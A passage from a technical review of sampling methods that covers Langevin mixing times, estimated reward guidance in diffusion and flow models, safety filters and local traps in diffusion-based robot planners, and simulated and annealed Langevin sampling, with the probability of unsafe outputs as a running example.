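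They prove that the probability of coming near any narrow component within n steps is at most n·exp(−cd), where c > 0 depends on the widths and centres but not on d. After n steps, the total variation distance to the target is at least (1 − w₀)(1 − n·exp(−cd)), where w₀ is the wide component's share of the target. If the wide component is unsafe and holds 20% of the target, the sampler would produce almost only unsafe outputs for a number of steps exponential in d. The proof also covers narrow components that are not Gaussian, provided their tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's, their gradients don't change too abruptly, and the wide component is sufficiently wider than they are.

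A typical point of the wide component lies so far from the narrow ones that they contribute exponentially little to the gradient. The gradient there therefore points to the centre of the wide component, and the sampler would have to find a narrow one by chance.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in 100 dimensions with a mixture of one wide component, which had variance 3 and 20% of the probability, and two narrow ones, which had variance 1 and 40% each and were centred at (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1). Langevin sampling from the wide component found neither narrow one in a million steps. The straight line from a typical starting point to a narrow centre goes downhill in energy all the way, so an estimate based on barrier height would have predicted a quick escape. The obstacle is entropic, because there is so much more volume far from the centre that the noise keeps the sampler there. The narrow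 centres are also further out than the theorem allows for these widths (a squared distance of d, when the limit is about 0.23d), so the difficulty also occurs outside the cases that the proof covers.

A common remedy is annealed Langevin sampling, which starts on a version of the target blurred with Gaussian noise and reduces the noise in stages. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under a similar condition on the centres, this method has the same exponential difficulty if the largest noise level stays below a constant as d grows. They also tested it on images of handwritten digits, half of them with inverted colours. When the sampler started from inverted images with a maximum noise level of 1, it still tended to produce inverted images after 100,000 steps. With a maximum of 50, it produced both kinds. The experiment illustrates the effect of the initial noise level, but its modes are colour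 schemes and are unrelated to harm.

Their remedy, Chained Langevin Dynamics, divides the output into small patches and samples one patch at a time, conditional on the patches already drawn. Each run then explores only Q dimensions, where Q is the patch size. If every conditional distribution is smooth and single-peaked outside some radius, the total number of steps grows roughly as d³ for a fixed Q, with a constant that is exponential in Q. In the 100-dimensional test, patches of ten coordinates reached both narrow components within 1,000 steps and recovered the right shares with more steps. Patches of 50 failed much as ordinary Langevin sampling did.

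The method needs the gradient of each conditional distribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that the full distribution determines these conditionals, but the conditionals can be hard to compute. For a reward-tilted target, the conditional distribution of the first patch depends on the average of exp(λr) over all possible completions of the output. A similar expectation makes exact sampling with a diffusion model intractable. The method is therefore practical only where a developer can estimate that average well.

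### How the starting point decides the outcome

A sampler can be exponentially slow from one start and fast from another. Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026), in *Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models*, prove this for a standard problem in statistics, recovering a hidden direction v from a noisy matrix

M = G + (θ/N) v vᵀ.

Here G is an N × N matrix of random noise and θ is the strength of the signal. The sampler moves on a sphere of radius √N, and its target density is proportional to exp(β⟨x, Mx⟩/2). Since x and −x have the same density, any cluster around M's top eigenvector has a mirror image on the opposite side of the sphere.

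Let β = α/θ, where θ is large but fixed as N grows. If α < 1, a typical draw is unrelated to the hidden direction, and the sampler mixes from every start in a time proportional to log N. If α > 1, the target splits into two opposite caps, and the worst-case mixing time (with a threshold of 1/4) is exponential in N. But the mixing time is still proportional to log N if the starting distribution is symmetric between the two caps, such as the uniform distribution on the sphere.

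The proof shows that near the equator between the caps, the drift pushes the sampler to one side within a time of order log N. The sampler settles within that cap about as quickly and then stays there for an exponentially long time. From a symmetric start, half of the runs go to each cap, which matches the target distribution, so no run needs to cross. If one cap were unsafe, runs that all began there would all stay unsafe for an exponentially long time, whereas with a uniform start, the unsafe share would quickly reach the target's 50%.

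Gheissari and colleagues also find the exact exponential rate. For 1 < α ≤ θ and a sufficiently strong signal, (1/N) log t_mix converges to

α/2 − (α − 1)²/(4θ²) − ½ log α − ½.

With α = 2 and θ = 30, the rate is 0.153. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, the worst-case mixing time is then on the order of exp(15), or a few million, at N = 100, and about 10⁶⁶ at N = 1,000. The rate reflects the low probability of the region around the equator, which the sampler must cross to change caps. Under the target, that probability is about exp(−0.153N).

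Barrier height alone greatly overestimates the escape time. The energy difference between the top of a cap and the lowest pass on the equator is (α/2)(1 − 1/θ)² per dimension, or 0.93 in this example, so Arrhenius' law would suggest a time near exp(0.93N). The true exponent is about a sixth of that, because a typical point in a cap is already well above the minimum energy and the equator has far more volume than the caps. Volume makes the crossing easier here, although it kept the sampler from reaching its goal in the Gaussian mixture. In high dimensions, the relevant quantity is therefore the free energy, which combines a region's energy with its volume.

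Escape is also faster when several passes have the same height, because their rates add. Two identical passes halve the escape time. Badiei Khuzani (2026), in *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, studies random landscapes in which the number of saddles grows exponentially with dimension. There, the number and curvature of the saddles contribute to the exponent itself, and the formula for a single saddle misses this contribution. The paper shows that mixing takes at least exponential time at low temperature, but it has no matching upper bound, so the true rate remains unknown.

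The fast result for spiked matrices depends on the symmetry of the target, which a reward favouring the safe cap would break. A uniform start might still send close to half of the runs to the unsafe cap, because the early drift decides where each run goes. Runs would then have to cross between the caps to correct the shares. To avoid waiting for these crossings, a developer would need a starting distribution that already sends close to the right share of runs to each mode.

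## Steering diffusion policies with reward gradients and safety filters

A diffusion model starts each sample from fresh noise, so samples don't have to cross barriers between modes as long as the noise flows into each mode in the right proportion. Guidance, which adds a reward-based term to each denoising step, would set that proportion correctly if developers could compute the term exactly. In practice they estimate it, and the estimates can leave the split between safe and unsafe modes the same as in the base model. Robot planners often add a filter that enforces a safety rule at each step, but such filters can split a plan into two disconnected parts.

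### Exact guidance and its few-sample estimate

Count time as flow models do, from t = 0 for pure noise to t = 1 for the finished output X₁. (Flow models are close relatives of diffusion models that learn a velocity from noise to data.) Let p_t be the base model's density for the noisy state at time t. Tilting gives each pair of noisy state and finished output an extra weight of exp(λ r(X₁)). Averaging over the finished outputs gives the tilted density of the noisy state,

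π_t(x) = p_t(x) h_t(x) / Z,  with h_t(x) = E[exp(λ r(X₁)) | X_t = x].

The function h_t is the Doob h-function. Taking logarithms and gradients gives ∇log π_t = ∇log p_t + ∇log h_t, so exact guidance adds ∇log h_t to the learned score. The starting noise must also be independent of the finished output, since otherwise the noise itself would need tilting. Dandapanthula and Boffi meet this condition with a "memoryless" schedule, which adds noise of size √(2(1 − t)/t) at time t.

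Since developers can't compute h_t exactly for a real model, they draw k possible completions of the noisy state, average exp(λr) over them, and differentiate the logarithm of that average. Drawing a completion may take a denoising run of its own, so k is usually small. When k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so on average the guidance follows the gradient of λE[r(X₁) | X_t = x]. The exact formula uses the log of the average of exp(λr) instead, which differs from λ times the average reward whenever the possible completions have different rewards. This bias remains as the steps get finer, although Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the random error in the individual estimates averages out along a run.

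A shortcut that needs less computation scores only the network's best guess at the finished output. Howard and Nüsken use this guess, with the reward scaled up in proportion to t. For a noisy state halfway between two modes, the best guess is their midpoint, which may be an output the base model would never produce. They point out that the reward gradient alone doesn't sample the tilted distribution, so they weight many parallel runs to correct for this.

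### Too much concentration within a mode

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the bias exactly for a base model with one Gaussian mode and the reward r(x) = −|x − a|², which peaks at a. If v is λ times the mode's variance in some direction, the true tilt multiplies that variance by 1/(1 + 2v), while guidance with k = 1 multiplies it by exp(−2v). At v = 2 the factors are 0.2 and 0.018, so the guided samples' standard deviation in that direction is less than a third of what it should be.

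Estimated guidance also produces the wrong mean. Under the true tilt, the mean moves a fraction 2v/(1 + 2v) of the way to a, the point with the highest reward. This fraction is 80% at v = 2 and never reaches 100%. Under estimated guidance, the fraction passes 100% near v = 0.85 and is about 128% at v = 2, so the samples cluster tightly around a point beyond a.

More completions help very little. The paper proves that using k completions instead of one moves any sample path by at most a constant times √(log k), a bound that is only 1.8 times as large for 1,000 completions as for eight.

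Turning down the reward doesn't fix the problem either. A lower constant λ can bring the variance factor back to 0.2, but the mean then travels 97% of the way to a instead of 80%. The paper's remedy is to vary the strength during the pass:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ s_t²),  with s_t² = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the mode, and s_t² is the variance of the finished output given the noisy state. At v = 2 the schedule starts at λ/5, when the output is still very uncertain, and rises to λ at the end. The schedule is exact for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and needs no extra computation. For a real model, σ is unknown, so it is treated as a setting to tune.

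They tested this damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. With a reward for brightness in one corner of the picture, ordinary guidance removed the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder in a bright scene. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur. These comparisons are based on looking at four images per setting, and none of the rewards measures harm.

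### Why estimated guidance may not choose the safe mode

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove three results about the choice between modes, using two equally likely Gaussians centred at μ and −μ. The reward is 0 on the positive side and −R on the negative side, like a pass/fail safety check.

- Exact guidance ends on the safe side as often as the target does, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)).
- Estimated guidance ends there with probability 1/2, for any finite number of completions.
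- Running estimated guidance n times and keeping the output with the highest reward gives 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

The middle result occurs because the gradient is zero, which is also why plain Langevin steps fail on a flat penalty. The gradient is zero for every sampled completion, even when half of them have failed the check, so the guided run is identical to an unguided one. Damping has no effect because it only rescales the gradient.

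In a simulation with μ = 5 and λR = 5, guidance with one completion chose the safe side in 50.2% of runs. The best of two runs was safe 74.0% of the time, the best of four 93.1% and the best of eight 99.6%, all close to the predicted 1 − 0.5ⁿ. But best-of-n doesn't sample the tilted distribution, because its result doesn't depend on λR. At λR = 1 the target is 73% safe, but the best of eight runs is still safe 99.6% of the time. If the check mistakenly favoured the unsafe side, selection would concentrate on that side just as fast. When only a tenth of the base model's probability is safe, the chance of getting at least one safe run is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so reaching 99% takes 44 runs.

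In the paper's repeat of the simulation with a smooth bump of reward centred at x = 3, ordinary guidance did send more runs to the positive side, so the theorem doesn't show that estimated guidance can never select a mode. The paper's analysis of smooth rewards explains why the selection is still weak. A sampled completion usually stays in the mode nearest to the current state, so a distant mode contributes almost nothing to the estimate, however high its reward. In the exact h-function, a distant mode's reward enters through an exponential and can outweigh the distance.

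The effect appears on a two-dimensional checkerboard, where the base model spreads its samples evenly over 18 squares and the reward is a smooth bump near the centre, with λ = 10. The total variance of the samples should be 0.457, but it was 1.930 with one completion and 1.397 with eight, because many samples remained in squares far from the bump. These variances are about four and three times the correct value, even though the same method shrinks a single mode too much.

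The FLUX.1 prompt was for a diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE. A vision-language model supplied the reward by judging whether the word was clearly legible. The table gives the model's average probability of answering "yes".

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one completion | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight completions | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
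| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, and picking the best of 16 images nearly eliminated the differences between methods. The evidence is weak. Each row comes from only 20 images, so the gap between damped guidance and no guidance is within the error. The eight-completion runs also used half the guidance strength of the one-completion runs, and the same judge selected and graded the images. Because the experiment concerns legible lettering, it supports the mechanism but is little evidence of how often guidance would fail on a harm-related reward.

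The paper lists other limits. Its formulas cover Gaussian modes and mostly quadratic rewards under the memoryless schedule, the damping rule comes from the same Gaussian analysis, and the paper leaves reinforcement learning policies to future work.

### When the denoising pass settles on a mode

The two-Gaussian example also shows when a push can still change the outcome. At time t, each mode has become a Gaussian centred at ±tμ with variance σ_t² = (1 − t)² + t²σ². Comparing the two densities at a noisy state x gives the probability that it will finish in the positive mode,

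P(positive | X_t = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2tμx/σ_t²)).

Early in the pass, t is small and the probability is near one half. The probability moves close to zero or one once the distance between the two centres exceeds the width of the noise.

We again use μ = 5, σ = 1 and λR = 5, and follow a sample on the typical path into the unsafe mode, x = −tμ. The last column gives the strength of exact guidance, ∇log h_t, at the sample's position.

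| Time t | Chance of still finishing safe | Completions needed, on average, to see a safe one | Exact guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 2,300 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.00002% | 5 million | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | about one in 70 billion | 70 billion | 0.00000002 |

A sample's mode is almost certain by t = 0.3, with 70% of the pass still to run. Exact guidance is strongest before then and fades afterward because it has already sent the right share of samples to each side. A method that starts pushing at t = 0.4 misses this period, so to change the mode it would have to push the sample against the learned score and past a midpoint 2.8 standard deviations away. That distance grows to five standard deviations by the end of the pass. A weaker push only moves the sample to a higher-reward part of the unsafe mode.

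If the sampler adds no noise along the way, as is usual for flow models, the run settles into a mode even earlier. In this symmetric example, a run that starts on the negative side can never cross zero, so the starting noise alone determines the mode. Redrawing the starting noise can therefore work when stronger guidance fails.

The speciation time is when the modes separate, and a feature's critical window is the interval in which it becomes fixed. Narrow modes that each lie a distance m from their midpoint separate roughly when tm = 1 − t. If two images each differ from their midpoint by one unit in each of 10,000 coordinates, then m = 100 and the modes separate near t = 0.01. Features that differ in only a few coordinates settle later. An unsafe overall layout is therefore fixed almost at once, while an unsafe detail may still be correctable for much of the pass.

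### How safety filters break a plan

Robot planning often uses a hard rule, such as keeping out of a region, instead of a reward. The rule has the form b(x) ≥ 0, where b is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary. For a round obstacle scaled to radius 1, b is the squared distance from the centre minus 1, so its lowest possible value is −1, at the centre.

One can turn such a rule into a reward and follow its gradient. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the planner Diffuser in a maze with two obstacles. Without guidance, the lowest values of b were −0.98 and −0.89, so some plans passed almost through the centres of the obstacles. With gradient guidance, they were −0.79 and −0.98, and the average task score fell from 1.02 to 0.50.

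SafeDiffuser uses a control barrier function instead. It requires

db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0

at every waypoint of the plan, where t is denoising time and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, b may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, at the boundary it may not fall at all, and inside the obstacle it must rise. After each denoising step, a small optimisation problem finds the least change to the update that satisfies the rule.

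Sampling starts from noise, so the waypoints initially lie scattered on all sides of the obstacle. Suppose that most of them later form a route on the left while one remains on the right. The learned model pulls that waypoint towards its neighbours, through the obstacle, but the filter cancels the pull at the boundary, and the waypoint stays there until the pass ends. The filter therefore acts as an infinitely high energy barrier while samples still need to cross it.

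Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) give two formal definitions in *SafeFlowMatcher*. Under the one they attribute to SafeDiffuser, a plan contains a trap if some waypoint lies exactly on the boundary, b = 0, and is more than a chosen distance ζ from the waypoint before it. Their own definition drops the boundary condition and counts any jump longer than ζ, because early intervention can also break a plan away from the obstacle, which the older definition misses. Both definitions depend on the choice of ζ, so trap rates from different papers may not be comparable.

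A trapped plan can pass its safety check and still be dangerous, because the filter tests only the waypoints. A robot moving between two distant waypoints may hit the obstacle between them.

### Letting the route form before enforcing the rule

Xiao and colleagues propose two ways to let waypoints cross early. Their relaxed version adds slack to the rule and reduces that slack to zero by the end of the pass, with 50 extra denoising steps to repair the plan. Their time-varying version starts with a boundary loose enough for the initial noise to satisfy, then tightens it to the real one. They report in text and figures that both can resolve traps.

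SafeFlowMatcher goes further and leaves the filter off until it has a whole plan. It first runs a flow model for one step, which gives a rough but connected plan. It then refines that plan over 256 steps with the filter on, while shrinking the model's velocity in proportion to 1 − t so that the plan doesn't drift. Yang and colleagues tested each method over 100 trials in a maze with two obstacles, and counted a plan as safe if b stayed at or above 0.01.

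| Method | Plans with a trap | Lowest b | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no filter | 0% | −0.825 | 1.57 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% | 0.010 | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 72% | 0.010 | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 69% | −0.003 | 1.51 |
| Flow model, basic filter throughout | 100% | 0.010 | 1.14 |
| Flow model, relaxed filter throughout | 12% | 0.010 | 1.40 |
| Flow model, time-varying filter throughout | 41% | −0.002 | 1.35 |
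| SafeFlowMatcher without slack | 2% | 0.010 | 1.62 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 0.010 | 1.63 |

SafeFlowMatcher is best compared with the flow model that uses a basic filter throughout, because both share the same trained network. Even without slack, planning before filtering reduced traps from 100% to 2%. This fits the explanation of timing above, since the filter only has to move the waypoints slightly once they are all on the same side.

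Yang and colleagues also prove that every waypoint reaches the safe region within a time of at most

t_w + (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)),

where t_w is when the slack ends, b is the waypoint's value at that moment, δ is the required margin, and ε and ρ set the strength of the filter. For their maze settings (δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, ρ = 0.9), the second term is about 12.6 for a waypoint on the obstacle's edge, yet the whole refinement lasts only one unit of time. Unless the code measures time differently, safety in these runs is an observed result that the theorem doesn't cover. The method could also fail if the rough route went through a passage that an obstacle blocks completely, since the refinement step makes local changes and has no mechanism for choosing another route.

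Another option is to check safety at every denoising step, but on finished plans. In *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025) sample several completions of the plan at each step, weight each by whether it satisfies the constraint, and move along the weighted average of their denoising directions. Their method, JM2D, never differentiates the constraint, so it can use a pass/fail check that gives failed completions no weight. However, some completions must pass, and these become too rare to find once sampling has settled on a mode.

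They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a line while avoiding obstacles that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of trials that were both safe and successful, with 500 trials for each obstacle layout.

| Method | Obstacles top left | Top right | Both | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance (MPD) | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| SafeDiffuser | 15% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
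| Projection of whole plans (DPCC) | 87% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| JM2D | 77% | 83% | 84% | 75% |

In the cluttered layout, SafeDiffuser averaged 22.9 constraint violations, gradient guidance 12.7, projection 6.5 and JM2D 0.3. JM2D's success rate depended heavily on the quality of the completions used for evaluating plans. It succeeded in at most 13% of trials in any layout without extra denoising, and in 70–84% with ten extra denoising steps per evaluation.

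A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that projection can trap samples in a bad mode. The training data formed a ring, and a new constraint allowed only part of it. Projection moved every noisy sample into the allowed region at each step. All 64 final samples satisfied the constraint, but 31 lay far from the ring. Jung and colleagues traced one of these to an early noisy state that was outside the data, where projection kept it even though the ring had valid points. JM2D placed 60 of its 64 samples in the allowed part of the ring.

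JM2D uses the same weighting to sample a plan together with an emergency manoeuvre that would stop the robot safely. In a maze with thickened walls, it succeeded safely in 94% of runs, compared with 90% for a planner that checks each plan only after finishing it. Restricting the emergency manoeuvre to certain directions lowered these rates to 76–88% for JM2D and 60–62% for the other planner. JM2D makes safe plans more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so it still needs a final safety module. Sampling completions at every step also makes it slower.

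### Choosing the route by search

A planner can also choose the route outside the denoising process. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) first groups the robot's states from recorded demonstrations into a few dozen to a few hundred typical states. These become the nodes of a graph, and an edge connects two nodes if the demonstrations contain a movement from one to the other. Before planning, the method deletes every node that breaks a safety rule. A shortest-path search then picks the route, and a diffusion model fills in the short segments between consecutive nodes. The search determines whether the robot goes left or right around an obstacle, and it has no barrier to cross between the two routes.

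Their theory describes the damage a safety push can do, which they call manifold rupture. Realistic plans lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible plans, and the learned score pulls a sample back to it. If the part of the safety push pointing away from the surface exceeds the strongest possible pull by enough to account for noise and the surface's curvature, the sample's expected distance from the surface grows at the next step. The plan may then satisfy the safety rule but require movements that the robot can't make.

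They also bound the risk of straying from the route. For a plan of length H split into M segments, the probability that any segment strays by more than the safety margin δ is at most 2M·exp(−2Mδ²/(σ²H)), where σ² sets the size of the random deviations. When δ² = σ²H, the bound is 27% for one segment and 0.05% for five. The result assumes that the errors in different segments are independent and behave like a random walk with both endpoints fixed.

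In a maze with one unsafe region near a narrow corner, they ran 100 episodes with random starts and goals.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Hit a wall | Entered the unsafe region | Smallest planned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.924 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 36% | 40% | 23% | 0.010 |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.770 |

SafeDiffuser's planned waypoints never entered the unsafe region, but the robot entered it in 23% of episodes, slightly more often than with no filter. A positive margin at the waypoints is therefore not enough evidence that a plan is safe to execute. However, the comparison favours the graph method because it includes only the basic version of SafeDiffuser, which is the most prone to traps, and leaves out SafeFlowMatcher.

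Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the search returns a single route and that the method doesn't guarantee safety for every arrangement of obstacles. The method also suits walking and navigation better than handling objects. Two similar arm positions can allow very different next movements depending on what the hand is holding, and a graph built from such states could merge them into one node.

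### Planners that keep several routes open

The same trade-off appears in planners that use no diffusion model. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025) studies a small car that replans as it drives. The standard planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 1,024 control sequences, keeps the best 10%, fits a Gaussian to them and repeats. If one route scores much better over the next two seconds, all the sequences it keeps follow that route, and the planner stops sampling the alternatives. When the route turns out to be a dead end, the new samples still cluster around the old plan.

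Their version first discards sequences that would cause a collision, unless all of them would. It then groups the remaining trajectories by shape and fits a separate Gaussian to each group. This can keep a lower-scoring route available until the higher-scoring one fails.

They ran 2,700 trials with U-shaped obstacles that opened towards the car, with 50 random starts and goals for each of 54 combinations of width and depth. A trial succeeded if the car reached its goal within ten seconds without a collision. Two modes did better than one with the deeper and wider obstacles. With the deepest and widest ones, the advantage was largest when the planner also adjusted the unused route to the car's new position before each replanning.

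A separate test with 12 traps in each of 342 random environments gives exact success rates.

| Samples per plan | One mode | Two modes | Three modes | Four modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 35.7% | 73.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 2,048 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

Adding a second mode without adding samples helped the one-mode planner much more than doubling its samples did. With four modes the success rate fell again, probably because each mode had too few samples to improve its route. On a real car facing a virtual trap, the one-mode planner succeeded in 20% of trials and the two-mode planner in 85%, and none of the two-mode runs got stuck. A robot in one of these traps stops making progress, so the figures measure escape from bad routes in general, and collisions are only one kind of failure.

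## Cooling schedules and annealed Langevin sampling

Annealing makes it easy to cross between modes at the start of a run, then gradually restores the original landscape. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two procedures that go by this name. One lowers the sampler's temperature towards zero, so that the run ends at the point of lowest energy. The other keeps the noise constant and changes the target in stages, from an easy distribution to the one of interest, so that the run ends with a random draw from it. If the first procedure worked perfectly, it would return the lowest-energy output every time, whether or not that output is safe.

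### Simulated annealing and the critical depth

Simulated annealing runs the Langevin equation with a temperature T(t) that falls over time. If it falls slowly enough, the samples stay close to the distribution exp(−U/T(t)), which concentrates on the lowest point of U as T goes to zero. How slowly the temperature must fall depends on the critical depth, E*. To reach the global minimum from a local minimum, a sample must climb at least as high as the lowest pass on the way. The critical depth is the largest such climb over all local minima.

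The standard schedule is

T(t) = E / log t.

If E is greater than E*, the probability that the run is near the lowest energy tends to one. If E is smaller, it may not. Earlier work established this threshold, and *Simulated Annealing from Continuum to Discretization* (Tang and Zhou, 2021) adds a rate of convergence.

The threshold follows from Arrhenius' law. A sampler leaves a well of depth D at a rate of about exp(−D/T), which equals t^(−D/E) under this schedule. The integral of this rate over all future time is infinite if D is at most E, so the run is certain to leave eventually. If D is greater than E, the integral is finite and the run has a positive chance of never leaving.

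In the double well with the sloping reward, the safe well is 0.357 deep and the unsafe one 0.158, which is also the critical depth. With E = 0.2, the temperature reaches 0.05 at a time of about 55. Of the runs in the unsafe well at that moment, 99% will have left by a time of about 11,000, while only about 1% of the runs in the safe well will ever move to the unsafe one. With E = 0.1, a run that is in the unsafe well when the temperature reaches 0.05 has only about a 10% chance of ever leaving.

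Deeper wells make the schedule very slow. With E = 1, T reaches 0.1 at a time of about 22,000 and 0.05 at about 490 million, because halving the temperature squares the time. The number of steps can be even larger than these times. Tang and Zhou's proof for the discrete algorithm covers step sizes such as k^(−θ) for the kth step, with θ between ½ and 1. Even with θ just above ½, k steps cover only about 2√k units of time, so reaching T = 0.1 takes about 120 million steps.

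Their bound on the probability of ending more than δ above the minimum energy is, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent,

C · t^(−min(δ/E, ½(1 − E*/E))).

In the double well, an output in the unsafe well is about 0.2 above the minimum. The bound then falls fastest with E near 0.56, where reducing the bound tenfold requires a run about 620 times as long. With E = 0.2, the same reduction requires a run more than three billion times as long. This is only an upper bound, and the escape rates above suggest that actual performance is much better in this example. But C may grow exponentially with the dimension.

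These results don't directly address safety, but annealing can make sampling less safe. In the earlier ten-dimensional example with a narrow unsafe mode, the target at T = 1 has 94% of its probability on safe outputs, but its lowest-energy point is in the unsafe mode. Perfect simulated annealing would therefore produce an unsafe output on every run. Cooling only the reward temperature would avoid this, provided that the reward is correct.

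### Cooling too fast

Practical schedules usually cool much faster than E / log t, for instance by a fixed percentage per step. The total future escape rate is then finite for a well of any depth. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (Journel and Monmarché, 2022) proves that Langevin dynamics with momentum can be trapped in this way. Under an E / log t schedule, a run has a positive probability of staying forever in a well that is deeper than E and doesn't contain the global minimum, apart from some unusual landscapes that the proof excludes. If the temperature falls faster than any logarithmic schedule, a run that starts close enough to a local minimum, however shallow, has a positive probability of settling there for good. Momentum makes the sampler move faster within a basin but doesn't change the threshold. Recording the best point visited doesn't help, since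 a trapped run never visits a better one.

Runs that cool too fast keep roughly the mode shares of the temperature at which they stopped crossing between modes. In the earlier example with an unsafe mode twice as wide as the safe one, the unsafe mass is 89% at T = 2 and 5.7% at T = 1. If runs stop crossing near T = 2, about 89% of them will stay in the unsafe mode. Further cooling only moves each run closer to the bottom of its basin, so the energy of the outputs keeps falling while the unsafe share doesn't change.

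### Restarting instead of cooling

Simulated annealing uses one falling temperature both to find the right basin and to reach its lowest point. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2026) separates these two tasks. Its method runs N Langevin chains at a constant temperature, keeps the lowest-energy point that any chain visits, and follows the gradient downhill from there without noise.

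Suppose a developer wants an energy within ε of the minimum, with a failure probability of at most δ. Write L = log(1/δ), and let E again be slightly more than the largest barrier. Kontoyiannis and Meyn estimate the total running time as

- exp(LE/ε) for simulated annealing, and
- N exp(LE/(ηN)), plus a term of order log(1/ε), for restarted Langevin.

The attraction margin η is an energy gap such that gradient descent reaches the optimum from any point whose energy is less than η above the optimum's. High accuracy therefore takes little computation once a chain has found the right basin. With E = 1, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the estimates are about 10¹³ for simulated annealing and 400 for a single restarted chain. These are low-temperature approximations on a logarithmic scale, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

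In Kontoyiannis and Meyn's experiments, restarted Langevin and simulated annealing both had to come within 0.00001 of the minimum in 95% of runs. On a two-dimensional test function with two equal global minima, restarted Langevin needed 0.053 seconds of computation and simulated annealing needed 2.2 seconds. On another two-dimensional function, with almost 4,000 local minima, simulated annealing failed in all 200 trials with five times the computation that restarted Langevin needed. The comparison somewhat favors restarted Langevin. For the first function, Kontoyiannis and Meyn picked its best temperature from a large grid, and that temperature was about six times the value their theory suggests. Simulated annealing followed the slow logarithmic schedule throughout, which few people would use in practice.

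High dimension remains a problem for restarts. For independent draws at a fixed temperature, before any descent, the gap between the best of n draws and the optimum shrinks only as n^(−2/d). In 100 dimensions, halving that gap takes about 10¹⁵ times as many draws.

The method also has to compare energies, and a diffusion model gives the gradient of log p but usually not log p itself. Even with energies available, the method returns the lowest-energy point it finds, so it has the same weakness as simulated annealing when that point is unsafe. It also doesn't sample modes in proportion to their probability. When two minima are equally good, which one it returns depends largely on the starting point and the temperature. In low-temperature runs on the first test function, chains that started on one side rarely reached the minimum on the other.

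### Two paths to the target

Annealed Langevin sampling follows a path of distributions, indexed by s, from one that is easy to sample at s = 0 to the target π at s = 1. The sampler takes Langevin steps towards each distribution in turn, at a constant noise level. This is meant to put the right share of runs in each mode early on, while moving between modes is still easy.

The geometric path blends the target with a simple distribution ν, usually a Gaussian:

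π_s(x) ∝ ν(x)^(1−s) π(x)^s.

The gradient of the path's log density is (1 − s)∇log ν + s∇log π, which a program can compute whenever it can compute the gradient of the target. If ν is the base model p, the path becomes p(x) exp(sλr(x)), so moving along it raises the tilt strength from zero to λ. If ν is flat, the path is π^s, and the density temperature falls as s increases.

The noising path adds Gaussian noise to samples from the target, starting with a lot and decreasing to none, as in a diffusion model's denoising pass. Its gradient is much harder to compute, because for a tilted target it includes the same intractable expectation as exact guidance.

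Adding noise widens each mode without changing its share of the probability, so a 70/30 split stays 70/30 along the whole noising path. The geometric path can change these shares because it multiplies each mode by a power of ν. A mode far from ν's centre can nearly vanish and return only near the end of the path.

### Two failures of the geometric path

Chehab and colleagues prove that this can make annealing exponentially slow. They take ν to be a standard Gaussian and the target to be half that same Gaussian and half another of equal width, centred at a distance m. All runs start from ν, so they begin in the mode at zero. For m of at least 11, whatever the schedule, the total variation distance to the target at the end is at least

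1/20 − 16 exp(−m²/64) · (total running time).

At m = 40, a run would need more than 100 million units of time before the bound even permitted a distance of 1/40.

The schedule makes no difference because ν and π have almost the same shape to the left of the midpoint. Every blend of the two has energy x²/2 there, up to an additive constant and a variation of at most log 2. The sampler therefore faces an energy barrier of about m²/8 at every stage. At m = 40, this barrier is 200 times the temperature. If the mode at zero is unsafe, practically all runs end there, although the target places only half its probability on that mode.

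Their other example has a target with a single peak. It is half a Gaussian at m and half a nearly uniform slab from −m to 2m. Plain Langevin sampling copes with this target, since its log-Sobolev constant is at most 324m³ and so grows only polynomially. But blending the slab with a Gaussian at zero creates a second peak near zero, with a valley between it and the one from the Gaussian at m. Runs start at the false peak and stay there. With δ_s = 6m³ exp(−(1 − s)m²/10), Chehab and colleagues prove that the distance to the target at stage s is at least

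1/5 − δ_s − 10m√δ_s · (running time so far).

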